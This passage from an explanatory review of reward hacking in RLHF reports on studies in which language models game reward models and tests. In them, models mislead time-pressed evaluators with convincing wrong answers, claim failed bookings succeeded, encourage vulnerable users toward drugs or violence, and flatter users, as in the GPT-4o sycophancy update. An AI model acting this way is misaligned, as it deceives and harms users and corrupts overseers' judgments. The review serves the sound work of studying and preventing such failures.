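The three alternatives did much better than offline training. The method with chosen questions did best, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched offline training with 200,000. That tenfold reduction combines the effects of live updates and chosen questions, so it doesn't measure the effect of live updates alone. It also doesn't show an advantage over periodic refresh, because the periodic method had not yet had its first refresh at 20,000 labels. The paper's projected thousandfold reduction extrapolates to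 a billion offline labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used.

Asghari and colleagues expected periodic training to improve as the interval between refreshes shrinks, but objected that training new models from scratch so often takes too much computing. They argued for online training because its small updates make frequent correction practical.

#### Why earlier online training collapsed

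In earlier online algorithms, the win rate against the starting model rose at first and then collapsed, even though developers kept correcting the reward model with new labels. They could return to a checkpoint from before the collapse or lower the learning rate to delay it, but both reduced performance.

The fix was a small change to the policy's update. For a response Y compared with another response Y′, the original update raised or lowered the probability of Y in proportion to

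P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½

If the reward model gives Y a 70% chance of beating Y′, Y gets a push of +0.2 and Y′ gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both. If ε were 0.05, the pushes would become +0.25 and −0.15. This probably helps because pushing a response down moves probability to all other text, including text that nobody has sampled or judged, and the nudge shifts the balance toward responses that the policy wrote.

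The nudge changed how the policy learned without changing the labels, which suggests that an outdated reward model wasn't the whole problem. A win rate alone can't show whether the policy was exploiting the reward model before the collapse or whether training had become unstable. In either case, relying on live labels would not have prevented the collapse.

### Better results per label, or less exploitation

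A win rate measures average quality, so a method can raise it without making exploitation less common. Asghari and colleagues evaluated their policies on 1,000 prompts, so an exploit that affected only one prompt could lower the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, however harmful the response was.

Their offline baseline also had a safeguard that hides overoptimization. They saved a checkpoint every 160 updates and kept the one with the highest win rate on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, as judged by the simulated labeler, so the offline results come from policies stopped at their best measured point. The best online policy was better than the best offline policy trained with the same number of labels, but this is little evidence of how badly either would have exploited its reward model if training had continued. With human judges, choosing among those 20 or so checkpoints would have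 taken about 20,000 extra comparisons, as many as the best method needed for training.

The preference for online summaries in the 2019 experiments and the results of Bai and colleagues' controlled test of fresher labels also concerned average quality. Wolf and colleagues came closer to measuring exploitation because they tracked the gap between proxy and gold scores, and they found that refreshing narrowed it. Neither they nor Asghari and colleagues compared how live correction and frequent refreshes affect that gap with equal numbers of labels. There is therefore good evidence that a reward model needs new labels, consistent with the loopholes that policies found in frozen Atari reward models, but the evidence that those labels must arrive during the run is mostly about efficiency.

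As in the Atari experiments, simulated labelers left out much of what makes live labeling hard. The noise in the newer experiments was random, and random mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, whereas a person can make the same misjudgments in every batch. Gao and colleagues named the gap between labels and real intentions as the main limitation of their work. They also suspected that reward models resemble one another. If so, a proxy may agree with a gold reward model more closely than it would with people.

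Asghari and colleagues used the same simulated labeler to train their policies and to grade them. The labeler was Gemini's reward model, which they did not update during the experiment. If a policy had learned a response style during online training that this model overrated, the new labels would have reinforced that style, and it would have appeared as an improvement in the final evaluation.

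## Updating the reward model without new human labels

Human labels on the policy's latest outputs give the reward model two things it lacks, examples of what the policy now writes and judgments of whether those outputs are good. The policy produces the examples anyway, so almost all the added expense and delay comes from the judgments. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 keep correcting the reward during training without asking people to judge the new outputs. Whether these methods restore the safety argument for online feedback depends mainly on where their judgments come from.

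### Reusing the old labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* relies entirely on labels that developers already have. It uses importance weighting, a statistical technique that here gives more influence to old comparisons that resemble what the policy writes now. Each comparison gets the weight

w = π(chosen|x) · π(rejected|x) / ( ρ(chosen|x) · ρ(rejected|x) )

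where π is the current policy and ρ is the starting model, which wrote both responses. The reward model then trains on the old comparisons again, with each one's loss multiplied by its weight.

Suppose the phone company's assistant, which learned to cite false clause numbers, started from a model that cited a correct clause in 9.9% of its replies and a false one in 0.1%, and that labelers compared 10,000 pairs of that model's replies. About two pairs would set a correct citation against a false one. If the current policy cites a clause in every reply and half of the clauses are false, each of those two pairs gets a weight of about 2,500, and together they make up about two thirds of the total weight. If the labelers looked up the clauses, these pairs push the reward model strongly toward dropping its bonus for citations. If they didn't, any mistake they made in these pairs is also weighted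 by about 2,500. Reweighting also can't add false citations to the data if the original 10,000 pairs contained none.

Large weights make the reward model depend on very few labels, and the paper's bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight. The researchers therefore flattened the weights in their language model experiments, mainly by raising them to the power of 0.001. If a pair becomes a million times as likely under the current policy, its weight then rises by only about 1.4%.

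After every 100,000 training samples, the researchers retrained the reward model and changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the starting model. A larger reward model supplied the original labels and judged the results. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter policy, ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and the new method beat them 73.6% of the time. Reweighting probably explains only a small part of this improvement. In a separate test with a single run of each variant, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the KL penalty change reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further under the same uncorrected reward model.

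*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) also uses the policy's new outputs, but without labels. Its method, DIAL, keeps training the reward model on the old human comparisons while adjusting the model's internal representation of text until a small second network can no longer tell old outputs from new ones. If good new replies end up with representations similar to those of good old replies, what the reward model learned from the old labels applies to the new replies too.

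Wu and Choudhury tested this during PPO on harmful-sounding questions, only some of which the policy should refuse. After each pass of policy training, they sampled the policy's responses and adapted the reward model to them. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than one trained with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions. Their more precise figures are for a different problem, transferring labels from one kind of data to another. For example, with ten labeled comparisons about safety, DIAL raised accuracy on the rest of the dataset from 84.5% to 92.0%.

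Matching the two sets of outputs doesn't guarantee that good outputs in one set are matched with good outputs in the other. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a model that learns to pick out the one vegetable in a list of fruit. It may learn the rule "not fruit", and matching doesn't prevent it from applying that rule to a list of vegetables with one fruit, where it picks the wrong items. In the phone company's case, frequent citations are the most obvious difference between the old and new replies, so DIAL would tend to hide them from the reward model. This might remove the undeserved bonus, but it wouldn't teach the reward model to tell a real clause from an invented one.

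### Comparing the policy with demonstrations

Demonstrations are examples of the behavior that developers want. They may contain information about what people want that comparisons of the policy's outputs lack, and developers can use them to build a reward that corrects itself. A classifier called a discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's latest outputs, and the policy receives more reward for outputs that more closely resemble demonstrations. If the policy starts to overdo something, the discriminator can learn to recognize the excess, which lowers the reward for it.

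*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) compares a frozen discriminator with one refitted during training. The language model GPT-5.1, rather than humans, wrote the demonstrations for the main experiments, which were 4,000 answers addressed to either adults or children. The discriminator takes eight numbers as input instead of the answer's text: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, a breakdown of the answer's topics, and its length. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer with those numbers is a demonstration.

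The frozen discriminator had learned that longer answers were more likely to be demonstrations. During training, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored the policy's answers above the demonstrations in more than 90% of comparisons. When the researchers refitted the discriminator on recent outputs, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

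They also tried leaving length out of the discriminator's inputs. The table shows how often each policy beat the original model, with another language model as the judge.

| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Length among the inputs | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on the demonstrations | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on the demonstrations | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |
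| Original model | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original model | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Before any reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model already beat the original 79.0% of the time, so training on the frozen reward that included length undid most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Refitting prevented this, but removing length from the frozen reward worked almost as well, which suggests that a frozen reward can be adequate if someone knows which feature the policy will exploit. Wiliński and colleagues could find the exploited feature by reading the coefficients of a small formula. Nobody can inspect the billions of weights in an ordinary reward model that way, so the advantage of refitting there is that it doesn't require identifying the exploit first.

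Refitting can only correct errors that are detectable from the inputs. An invented clause number hardly changes an answer's length or topics, and the helpfulness model might score it highly. A discriminator that reads the full text could in principle detect more errors, but it could also learn to respond to harmless quirks of wording, which the policy would then learn to imitate. The discriminator also penalizes differences from the demonstrations whether they are exploits or improvements, because the demonstrations give no information about behavior better than what they contain.

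### Judgments from another model

The most direct substitute for a labeler is a language model that compares the policy's new outputs. Its labels help only if they contain information about quality that the reward model lacks. A 2024 method samples the current policy's outputs, adds synthetic labels and retrains the reward model on them. In the off-policy correction paper's experiments, this method did worse than ordinary PPO with a fixed reward model in three of four settings. On summaries, its win rate was 57.1%, against 62.9% for PPO, and varied by nearly ten percentage points between runs. The experiments used a reimplementation because no public code was found, so they are weak evidence against the method, but they do show that labeling the current policy's outputs doesn't necessarily help.

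A capable outside model, such as the one that supplies the labels in Online AI Feedback, has been trained on a great deal of human writing, so it can often detect padding, flattery or repeated phrases even if the reward model never learned to penalize them. But its labels are only its estimates of what people want. If it overrates confident answers, new labels will keep raising the reward for confidence.

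Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use an outside model differently. They leave the reward model fixed and subtract penalties from its score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of active penalties that apply to y)

Every five training steps, Dynalize has a large language model, GLM 5.2, read 32 of the policy's latest responses, along with their scores and a note of which ones training is about to reinforce. GLM 5.2 looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favor and may write one new penalty, such as one for asking several questions at once. A smaller model then checks every response against all active penalties. Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses trigger it. This all runs in the background, so policy training doesn't wait for new penalties. Dynalize sets λ to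 0.5.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a clinical counselor, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists, and separately as a story writer. They measured quality with outside benchmarks. When the counselor was trained with the reward model alone, its benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training, while the reward model's score kept rising. With Dynalize, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 over the last quarter. The story writer's average over the same period was 56.0 with the reward model alone and 60.8 with Dynalize.

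By the end of training without penalties, about 60% of the counselor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew at the same pace until a penalty that explicitly covered the word took effect. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties, like human feedback, can only respond to a problem after it appears.

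They also tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 comparisons from the training responses. In each pair, the preferred response scored in the top quarter and triggered no penalty, while the other triggered at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 human comparisons behind the original reward model, retrained the reward model, and used it to train a new policy. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits Dynalize found in the new run differed from the earlier ones.

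This supports the worry that each correction just moves the policy on to the next exploit, but it tests only a single refresh. Baldo and colleagues also chose the preferred responses partly by the old reward model's scores, so any error that no penalty described could have put a bad response on the preferred side. Accuracy on held-out human preferences hardly changed either, going from 78.5% before the repair to 78.6% after it. Wolf and colleagues instead had a simulated labeler compare each new policy's outputs directly, and in their experiment repeated refreshes did narrow the gap between score and quality.

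### Replacing the judge with a program

For some tasks, developers don't need a learned reward model. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses a program to check each output against a fixed specification, for example by comparing a math answer with the known solution or running code on a set of tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that this removes the need for subjective human evaluation. Baldo and colleagues describe verifiable rewards as the standard in mathematics and coding, where they allow much longer optimization than preference models do.

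A correct checking program applies the same rule throughout a training run instead of extrapolating from examples, so the model can't exploit the errors that a learned reward model makes on unfamiliar text. A longer, more flattering or more confident solution gets no extra reward if its final answer is wrong. On these tasks, the reward can therefore stay frozen for a long run without becoming outdated.

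The program may still accept bad answers because its tests have gaps, reject good answers because it can't parse them, or check only part of what people want.

#### Answers that the program can't read

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how often a common math checker makes mistakes. Of the 360 responses it accepted, 345 (96%) were correct. But it accepted only 63% of all correct responses, because it missed many in unusual formats. A learned reward model handles varied formats better, but a policy can exploit it.

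Hong and colleagues therefore used the checker to correct a reward model during training. At each step, the policy generates 16 solutions to every problem, and the reward model scores them given the known answer. After the policy has trained on those scores, the method picks one solution that the checker accepts. An assistant language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the rewrite fails. The reward model then trains to score the correct version above the wrong one.

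They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over five sets of math problems:

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 54.9% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% |
| Checking program alone | 57.5% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% |

Before training began, the frozen reward model judged 89% of benchmark responses correctly. Around step 120, its scores for the policy jumped to nearly the maximum while the policy's accuracy collapsed. The updated reward model gave moderate scores throughout, and its own accuracy stayed close to 90%. A second model, from the Llama family, showed the same pattern.

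This is strong evidence that frequent updates can stop exploitation without new human labels. But the correction came from known answers and a reliable program, and the program alone did almost as well as the whole method. The experiment provides little evidence about counseling or customer service, where no such program exists. The wrong answers in the new pairs were edited versions of the policy's correct solutions, not its own exploits, so they probably helped by keeping the reward model's scores tied to whether the final answer was right.

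#### Passing the check in the wrong way

A program can also reward outputs that pass its test but don't satisfy the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to fix bugs in Python programs, with unit tests as the reward. The model learned to pass more tests by rewriting programs from scratch, even though its instructions told it to correct the existing code and not rewrite it. A programmer who wanted a small repair would have to review a whole new program.

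Damani and colleagues corrected this with human-written fixes. They trained a discriminator alongside the policy to tell human fixes from the policy's, and multiplied the two rewards:

R = (1 if the program passes its tests, otherwise 0) × D

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the fix. A complete rewrite that passes the tests but has a D of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05, while a small working repair with a D of 0.5 gets 0.5. A fix that fails the tests gets no reward, regardless of D. The method raised the share of working fixes from 50% to 65%, close to the share reached with unit tests alone, and kept the size of the edits near that of human repairs.

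Another experiment used a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker. Training on the checker alone led the policy to exploit the flaw, whereas adding the discriminator raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with very little exploitation. Demonstrations can protect a flawed checker because answers that exploit its flaws usually look different from genuine solutions. Demonstrations offer less protection against exploits that resemble genuine solutions.

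#### Repairing the program between runs

When developers find a gap in a checking program, they can add a test that closes it and start a new run. This is batch refresh with code in place of labels. The repair is easier to check than a retrained reward model because developers can read the new code and run it on old cases to see whether anything else has broken. *Reward Engine* (2026) takes the same approach to rewards for agents that use tools on open-ended tasks. It tests a reward on counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only after checking it against the cases accumulated so far, and then freezes the reward while it is in use.

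Such a repair still requires someone or something to notice the gap. If the policy learns to recognize the test inputs and return the expected outputs, the program will report a perfect score. Developers will discover the problem only by reading the code or running tests the policy hasn't trained on.

### What fast correction can and can't replace

These methods differ in how often they correct the reward and in what supplies the correction.

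| Work | What changes during training | How often | What supplies the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Reward model | Every 100,000 samples | Old comparisons, reweighted |
| Wu and Choudhury | Reward model | After each pass of policy training | Old comparisons, matched to new outputs |
| Wiliński and colleagues | Discriminator | In alternation with policy updates | Demonstrations by GPT-5.1 and ratings by another model |
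| Damani and colleagues | Discriminator | Alongside the policy | Demonstrations and a checking program |
| Hong and colleagues | Reward model | Every step | Known answers, a checking program and an assistant model |
| Baldo and colleagues | List of penalties | Every five steps | GLM 5.2 |

There is a good case for automatic correction on speed and cost. Human labels came hours apart even in the Atari experiments, whereas Cooper corrects the reward model after every step. Dynalize checked all of the roughly 100,000 responses in a run against its penalties, which would take one person about 3,400 hours at two minutes per response. Wu and Choudhury call repeated human labeling during training "often intractable". If the realistic alternative is a frozen reward model, even an imperfect automatic correction may be a large improvement.

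Dynalize can miss rare exploits even though it checks many responses. It can penalize only the patterns that GLM 5.2 finds in its samples of 32 responses, and it keeps a new penalty only if the pattern appears in responses to at least two prompts. An exploit in 10% of responses has up to an 84% chance of appearing at least twice in one sample. At 1%, the chance is about 4% per sample and 80% over the 40 samples in a run. At 0.1%, it is about 2% over the whole run. An automatic judge can therefore miss rare exploits for the same reason labelers do, unless developers use more compute for the search.

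Fast correction also can't make up for a wrong judgment. GLM 5.2, the demonstrations and the checking programs all stayed fixed during these runs, so each was a frozen standard that a policy could learn to satisfy in the wrong way. If GLM 5.2 doesn't flag a counselor who subtly encourages dependence, the policy won't be penalized for it, however often GLM 5.2 evaluates the replies. Human labelers share blind spots too, but they can report a wish or an objection that isn't in any earlier data. The safety argument of 2017 and 2018 relied on that possibility. With automatic correction, the argument still holds for exploits that an existing model or program can detect, but it is unsupported for other exploits.

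Developers can use both. Dynalize wrote only 20 penalties during its counseling run, each with a short description and references to example responses. A clinical psychologist could review such a list in less than an hour, remove penalties that discourage good practice, and add others for problems the model missed.

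## Whether labelers recognize exploitation when they see it

Correcting a reward model works only under five conditions, the third of which is that the labeler recognizes the exploit as bad. Simulated labelers met this condition by design, but people don't always meet it. Similarly, a psychologist who reviews an automatic judge's penalties can add a missing one only if she notices the problem herself.

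### Reward model error and labeler error

Suppose the phone company's assistant writes two replies that are identical except that one cites an invented clause. The reward model scores that reply half a point higher, so it predicts that labelers will choose it 62% of the time.

If labelers look up the clause, they might choose the honest reply 95% of the time. With enough labels, the refitted gap between the two scores approaches log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of choices that go to the reply with the invented clause. Here p is 0.05, so the gap is about −2.9. The fresh labels correct the reward model's error about what labelers prefer, and the bonus becomes a large penalty.

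If labelers don't look up the clause, they might think the reply that cites one sounds more authoritative and choose it 70% of the time. Refitting the reward model on those choices would give a reward gap of about +0.85. The model would then predict labelers' choices more accurately, but it would also reward invented clauses more than before. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of this wrong gap more precise.

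Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that help to keep these cases apart: what developers truly want, what people with limited time approve of, and what the reward model scores highly. If q is the true quality of a response, h is the score that would reproduce the labelers' choices and r is the reward model's score, then

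r − q = (r − h) + (h − q)

The first bracket is reward model error and the second is labeler error. Fresh labels reduce only the first. The two errors are related because a reward model trained on people's judgments can have the same weaknesses as those judgments. A policy that learns to exploit such a weakness in the reward model may then mislead people too.

Checking a minority of comparisons can be enough to remove the bonus for an invented clause, provided that the policy can't predict which replies labelers will check. Suppose labelers look up the clause in a share c of comparisons and behave as above with and without the lookup. The reply with the invented clause then wins 0.05c + 0.70(1 − c) of the time, which falls below one half once c exceeds about 31%. With lookups in 20% of comparisons, the bonus shrinks to 0.28. With lookups in half of them, it becomes a penalty of about 0.5.

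### Is judging easier than doing?

Leike and colleagues assumed that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it, and they supported this with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. If judging outcomes is similarly easier than producing them, people can train a policy to do things they couldn't do themselves.

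They also noted an exception to the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one: checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering it. They argued that the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation, since judging an explanation is typically easier than producing one. This is plausible for an honest explanation, but less clear for one that training has selected because people found it convincing.

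The assumption also concerns only how hard checking work is relative to producing it. Checking a program may take a tenth of the time needed to write it but still take an hour when the labeler has ten minutes. An unaided person can't evaluate some outcomes, however long they look. Leike and colleagues give as examples machine code, a folded protein, and the introduction of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects appear only later.

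One proposed remedy is a form of assisted evaluation called recursive reward modeling. People first train an agent on a narrow task that they can judge. That agent helps them judge the next agent, which does something harder, and so on. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, the user would rely on assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The user can judge each of these tasks more easily than a whole novel.

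Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would accumulate from one agent to the next. They also warned that the division into smaller judgments has to be complete, because the new agent may do anything on an aspect that nobody assesses. One agent could propose the division and another could look for gaps in it. But these assistants also learn from human feedback, so they help only if people make fewer mistakes judging the assistants' work than judging the original task.

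### Summaries that labelers could check quickly

The 2019 summarization experiments were an early sign of labeler error. Ziegler and colleagues found that the policy they trained online with 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. They hadn't designed it to copy, and their instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying.

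Copying made the policy's summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. They found 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with six of each from the starting model. One explanation for the copying is that labelers rewarded accuracy and copying was the easiest way for the policy to achieve it.

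Labelers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But copying the first three sentences of the source text beat the trained policy 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy, since checking for copied text is much faster than checking a paraphrase.

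If so, the online labels made the problem worse, because labelers kept rewarding the copying throughout the run. Collecting labels more slowly would have given the researchers a better chance of spotting the shortcut, but the labels would have contained the same error until someone noticed it.

The final evaluation couldn't reveal the labelers' shortcut either, because it used labelers from the same company with the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous", since such an evaluation shows that training has satisfied the labelers but not that they were judging what the researchers cared about. The overlap also casts some doubt on the 64% preference for online over offline summaries of Reddit posts, because some of that preference could reflect a closer fit to the shortcut.

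### Convincing wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested labeler error more directly by measuring how well people judged a policy's outputs before and after RLHF. They used two tasks with known answers and a 7-billion-parameter policy for each. One policy, based on Llama 2, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs for competition-style problems.

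For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward came from passing each problem's two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which policy had produced an output. In every setting, they approved more of the policy's outputs after it was trained, although the outputs' correctness barely changed.

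| Reward during training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Judgments that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of judged arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, model of general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

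The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazy. But the policy's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Its wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Asking for an explanation therefore gave the policy another way to persuade evaluators and didn't restore the evaluation assumption here.

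These policies received no new human labels during training, so the experiment didn't test online correction. But it suggests that such labels would have been unreliable. In the first setting, more than half the judgments of the trained policy's answers were wrong, which is worse than random guessing.

#### A dispute about the setup

The question-answering results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw none of the passage. Neither they nor the policy could reliably tell which answer was right, so the policy could raise its score mainly by arguing more persuasively.

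Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, and switched to the newer Llama 3.1 with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward model's score no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the exploitation didn't return. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the change of model or prompting must also have affected the exploitation.

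The critics didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The programming setup also cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, but they wrote in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect in that setup. The original researchers replied in the same post that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories. They had withheld the passage from the question-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

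That reply is a fair point about human supervision. The evaluators had the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They had three minutes. The study is still good evidence that people in this position approve persuasive wrong answers, but poor evidence that a well-built RLHF pipeline will teach a policy to write them when correct answers would also score well.

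### Users who reward the wrong thing

Unlike paid labelers, who work from instructions, ordinary users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for any reason. Their ratings are free to the developer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what could happen if a developer trained on such ratings.

In each round, the latest policy talked to simulated users, who rated its replies, and the researchers trained the policy directly on those ratings. The feedback was always fresh, and there was no separate reward model to exploit. Any exploitation had to work on the simulated users themselves, so the experiment isolates labeler error unusually well.

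The policy began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. Within a few rounds it learned harmful behavior in four kinds of conversation:

- It encouraged users who said they wanted to use drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded support.
- When a booking failed, it claimed success or steered the user away from booking. The user couldn't see the error.
- It left out the drawbacks when users asked whether to try something harmful.
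- It agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

Williams and colleagues had designed the simulated users to reward these things, and they called the feedback in the third case unrealistic. They therefore made only some users exploitable in the therapy-style conversations. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the policy learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

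The other 98% offered so little protection because careful labelers can outweigh careless ones only when the policy has to treat both groups alike. Suppose ordinary users give +1 for honest advice and −1 for encouragement, and vulnerable users do the reverse. A policy that is honest with everyone averages 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. A policy that can tell the groups apart averages 1.00 by giving each group the response it rewards.

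This threat is smaller with paid labelers, since the policy usually has no information about who will judge a reply. But Williams and colleagues point out that labelers who chat with the policy themselves, as they did for Bai and colleagues, may reveal something about themselves in the conversation. A policy can also target a kind of request instead of a kind of person. If labelers look up clauses for current tariffs but not for discontinued ones, the assistant can learn to invent clauses only for discontinued tariffs.

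Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using GPT-4o-mini to discard harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the policy from falsely claiming success, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

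The users were language models, so the experiment shows what training does if users' ratings reward manipulation, not how often real people give such ratings. Chandna and colleagues, one of whom co-led this study, acknowledge that risk and say it has already appeared in a deployed product, though through user feedback rather than paid labelers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

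OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and it also changed the model's training data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers. In a shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

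The results of automated tests before release looked good, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the experts' impressions and the favorable test results, and it released the update.

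By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This episode shows that real users' approval can pull a widely used model in a harmful direction, and that a trial with more users may not reveal the problem. As in the 2019 summarization work, the people who checked the result had much the same preferences as the people who had helped to train the model. The episode is not clearly a failed test of online reward model training, because OpenAI didn't report whether the ratings covered the new model's own answers or whether any reward model changed during the run.

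Fresh feedback also helped expose the problem, as user reactions were among the signals OpenAI monitored over that weekend. During training, a thumbs-up automatically counted as a reason to produce more of the same, whereas after release, staff interpreted what users reported and compared it with the behavior they had intended. The case is evidence against treating quick, unskilled approval as the goal, and some evidence for relying on skilled judgment, because the expert testers noticed something that the ratings and tests had missed.

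### Better judges and better information

Defenders of human correction can reply that these labelers were hurried, untrained or uninformed, and that developers can change all three. The evidence partly supports this. Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, which came from several people working without a time limit for the questions and from full sets of tests for the programs. Those policies answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less. Better judgments removed much of the incentive to persuade, but only on tasks where someone had already established the right answer.

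Recognizing exploitation sometimes depends more on information than on skill. A simulated user who can't see that a booking failed will reward the claim that it succeeded, but a labeler who has the booking system's error message can reject the claim in seconds. Developers could supply such records for many tasks that involve tools. Ziegler and colleagues instead proposed asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction. A labeler who only checks for copied sentences would have trouble doing either.

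Thorough checking takes longer. Suppose labelers need two minutes to compare two of the phone assistant's replies and five more to look up a clause. Checking 40% of 10,000 comparisons, just enough to turn the bonus for invented clauses into a small penalty, would add about 333 hours and double the labeling time.

AI assistance could reduce that cost by finding the clause or pointing to the line where a program fails, leaving the judgment to a person. In 2024, Wen and colleagues mentioned several such methods, including model-written critiques and debates between models, but noted that most studies hadn't tested whether they help with subtle, misleading errors. The booking experiment is a reason to insist on that test, since GPT-4o-mini recognized open encouragement of drug use or violence but often missed quieter steering. Reading the policy's own reasoning may not help much either. When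 Williams and colleagues had a trained policy write out its reasoning, the reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

Some mistakes become visible only with time. A person who asks whether to quit a job may be pleased with an encouraging answer today and regret it in three months. After the April update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would address this but requires waiting. A labeling scheme that corrects the reward model every few hours collects its labels too soon to include such judgments. Batch refresh can include them if developers wait, but in the meantime the policy keeps learning from people's first impressions.

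## Whether later correction removes what exploitation taught

By the time refitting the reward model lowers an exploit's score, the policy has usually earned reward for the exploit, and its weights still reflect that training. The last condition for correction is that further training removes the exploit and anything else the policy learned from it.

One view is that exploiting a reward model wastes training but does no important lasting harm. On this view, the policy learns to write padding or invented clause numbers, and its quality drops. Once the reward model stops favoring these things, the policy goes back to learning what labelers want. Developers lose time and compute, and some users may get bad answers in the meantime.

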